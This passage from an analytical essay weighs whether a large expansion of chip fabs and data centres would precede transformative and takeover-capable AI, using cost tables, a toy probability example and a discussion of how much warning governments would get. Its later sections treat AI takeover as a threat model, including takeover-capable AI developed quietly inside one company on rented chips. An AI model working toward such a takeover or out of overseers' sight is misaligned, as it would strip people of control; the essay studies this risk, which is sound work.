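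### Whether a tenfold expansion needs over a trillion dollars a year

The cost of the fabs does not support Greenblatt's figure. If $150 billion paid for TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity and its AI packaging, nine more copies would cost about $1.35 trillion. Spread over five years, that is $270 billion a year, less than half of what the four cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. Newer processes cost more per wafer, and memory makers would need new fabs too, but investors could still fund much of the expansion before AI earned a trillion dollars a year.

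However, nobody would build the fabs without expecting to sell the chips, and the data centres to hold the chips cost far more than the fabs. Patel expected the United States to add 20 gigawatts in 2026. Adding ten times that much each year would cost $10 trillion a year at $50 billion a gigawatt. The rent on one year's additions would be $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion a year, at $10 billion to $13 billion a gigawatt. In Patel's example, Anthropic's revenue is 1.5 times what it spends on compute to serve customers, so the table multiplies the rent by 1.5.

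| Ten times as much new compute each year | Yearly rent for one year's additions | AI revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gigawatts at present prices | $2.0–2.6 trillion | $3.0–3.9 trillion |
| 200 gigawatts, with chip designers giving up their profits | $1.4–1.8 trillion | $2.0–2.6 trillion |
| 67 gigawatts of chips that do three times as much work | $0.7–0.9 trillion | $1.0–1.3 trillion |

The second row assumes that chips make up 65 per cent of a data centre's cost and that half their price is profit, as Nvidia's 2025 results suggest. In the third row, AI designs better chips, so fabs need to grow only 3.3-fold. The improvement in chip design counts towards Greenblatt and Mallen's threshold, because they include efficiency gains from AI.

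All three rows are minimums because Greenblatt and Mallen start from a rising trend that already includes fab capacity that could switch to AI. Greenblatt's claim therefore holds if AI's earnings have to pay for the whole expansion, including chips and data centres, but not if speculative investors pay for it in advance.

The other half of the claim, that AI won't earn that much long before it is capable of takeover, is harder to test. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that if all the world's 27 million software engineers used AI agents costing $1,000 a month, AI companies would earn $324 billion a year. Google and Meta together earn about $400 billion a year from advertising. To earn $3 trillion, AI would therefore probably have to do a large amount of today's office work, and AI that could do that would already be close to transformative.

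But revenue could grow from $135 billion in late 2026 to $3 trillion by mid-2029 if it tripled every year, or by early 2031 if it doubled every year. Few companies have sustained such growth at this size, so these dates are only illustrations.

If chipmakers waited for that revenue before approving the fabs, construction and ramp-up would take another three to five years, and the fabs would reach full output between 2032 and 2036. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, so on his forecast the fabs would come too late even if AI earned trillions of dollars before then. His conclusion depends more on how long fabs take to build than on his doubts about revenue. That delay would matter much less to someone who expects transformative AI in 2040.

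A late arrival of transformative AI would not guarantee more fabs. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* includes a scenario in which growth in AI investment crashes around 2029 and settles at 5 per cent a year from 2032. At that rate, investment would take 47 years to rise tenfold. In the opposite scenario, investment accelerates as AI automation lifts economic growth to 30 per cent in 2035, and the leading company starts adding a gigawatt a week in 2036. The largest expansion in that scenario comes after AI has begun to transform the economy. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean chose these assumptions to explore their consequences, so neither scenario is a forecast.

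### Why more chips can mean both sooner and later

The puzzle in the exchange comes from confusing what a fab expansion causes with what it is evidence of. To separate the two, suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build and that, independently, there is an even chance that a large fab expansion will be complete in 2033.

| Difficulty | Chance | AI arrives without the expansion | AI arrives with the expansion |
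|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2029 | 2029 |
| Hard | 50% | 2040 | 2035 |

The expansion never delays AI, and if AI is hard to build, it brings AI forward by five years. But the expansion can come before AI only if AI is hard to build, and AI then arrives in 2035. The average date in all the other cases is about 2033. Someone comparing these outcomes would therefore find that AI arrived later when the expansion came first, even though the expansion had sped it up.

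News today that TSMC will build much more than expected should move forecasts of transformative AI earlier. The average forecast date is 2032 if the expansion is certain to happen, and between 2034 and 2035 if it is certain not to. In 2034, someone who still saw no transformative AI would already know that it was hard to build, and the new fabs would then be good evidence that it would arrive in 2035 rather than 2040.

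The example assumes that the date is the only way the expansion gives evidence about how hard AI is to develop. In practice, if AI's own earnings paid for many new fabs unusually early, this would also show that AI was already very useful, which would be another reason to expect transformative AI soon.

Greenblatt and Mallen also claimed that the need for new fabs would slow progress from clearly transformative AI to AI capable of takeover. If takeover-capable AI requires many more fabs than transformative AI, the interval between them will probably last at least as long as it takes to build those fabs. So although having more chips can bring takeover-capable AI sooner, needing more chips delays it.

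### How visible AI's importance would be beforehand

Greenblatt and Mallen care about the order because it affects how much warning the world gets. If takeover-capable AI doesn't require a large expansion of chip production, the public might see rising revenue and better products, but the most important progress could happen inside one company on chips it already rents. Governments could still learn about it from company disclosures or tests, but they would have no new industrial boom to alert them, and few outsiders would have a say in what the developer did.

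An expansion caused by AI itself would be much easier to notice. In Greenblatt and Mallen's example, OpenAI sells AI labour to ASML, and chip production accelerates before anyone has takeover-capable AI. People could see that AI was transforming a major industry, and would have years to respond while companies built the fabs. OpenAI would also depend on ASML and the Dutch government, giving them influence they might use to demand safety measures.

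The data centres would be just as conspicuous. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, has a workforce of more than 5,000. At the same ratio, building 200 gigawatts a year would take over 800,000 people, about the number of electricians in the United States. China might also benefit, because it leads the world in making most data-centre equipment other than chips.

If investors funded a fab boom in advance, it would be just as visible but harder to interpret. The new fabs would show that investors expected AI to become valuable, as they already do in 2026, and sceptics could reasonably call the boom a bubble. Even an expansion funded by AI revenue might not convince people if most of that revenue came from something familiar, such as advertising.

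If AI and chip production advanced together, people would have less warning. They would see huge orders, construction sites and some AI-designed chips, but AI capable of taking over might arrive while many of the fabs were unfinished. Greenblatt and Mallen were unsure whether a threefold expansion would be enough to make AI's importance obvious and spread power more widely.

A chip expansion gives useful warning of takeover-capable AI only if institutions can still act on it. One commenter argued that the original definition of takeover-capable AI was too loose, because if nobody else could ever build powerful AI, a leading developer might already have a 25 per cent chance of eventually taking control with better AI it built later. Greenblatt offered a stricter definition, under which AI is takeover-capable once plausible action by governments and other known institutions within a few months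 would no longer be enough to prevent a takeover. By that definition, people would have to recognise what the chip expansion means and start to act before AI passes that point.
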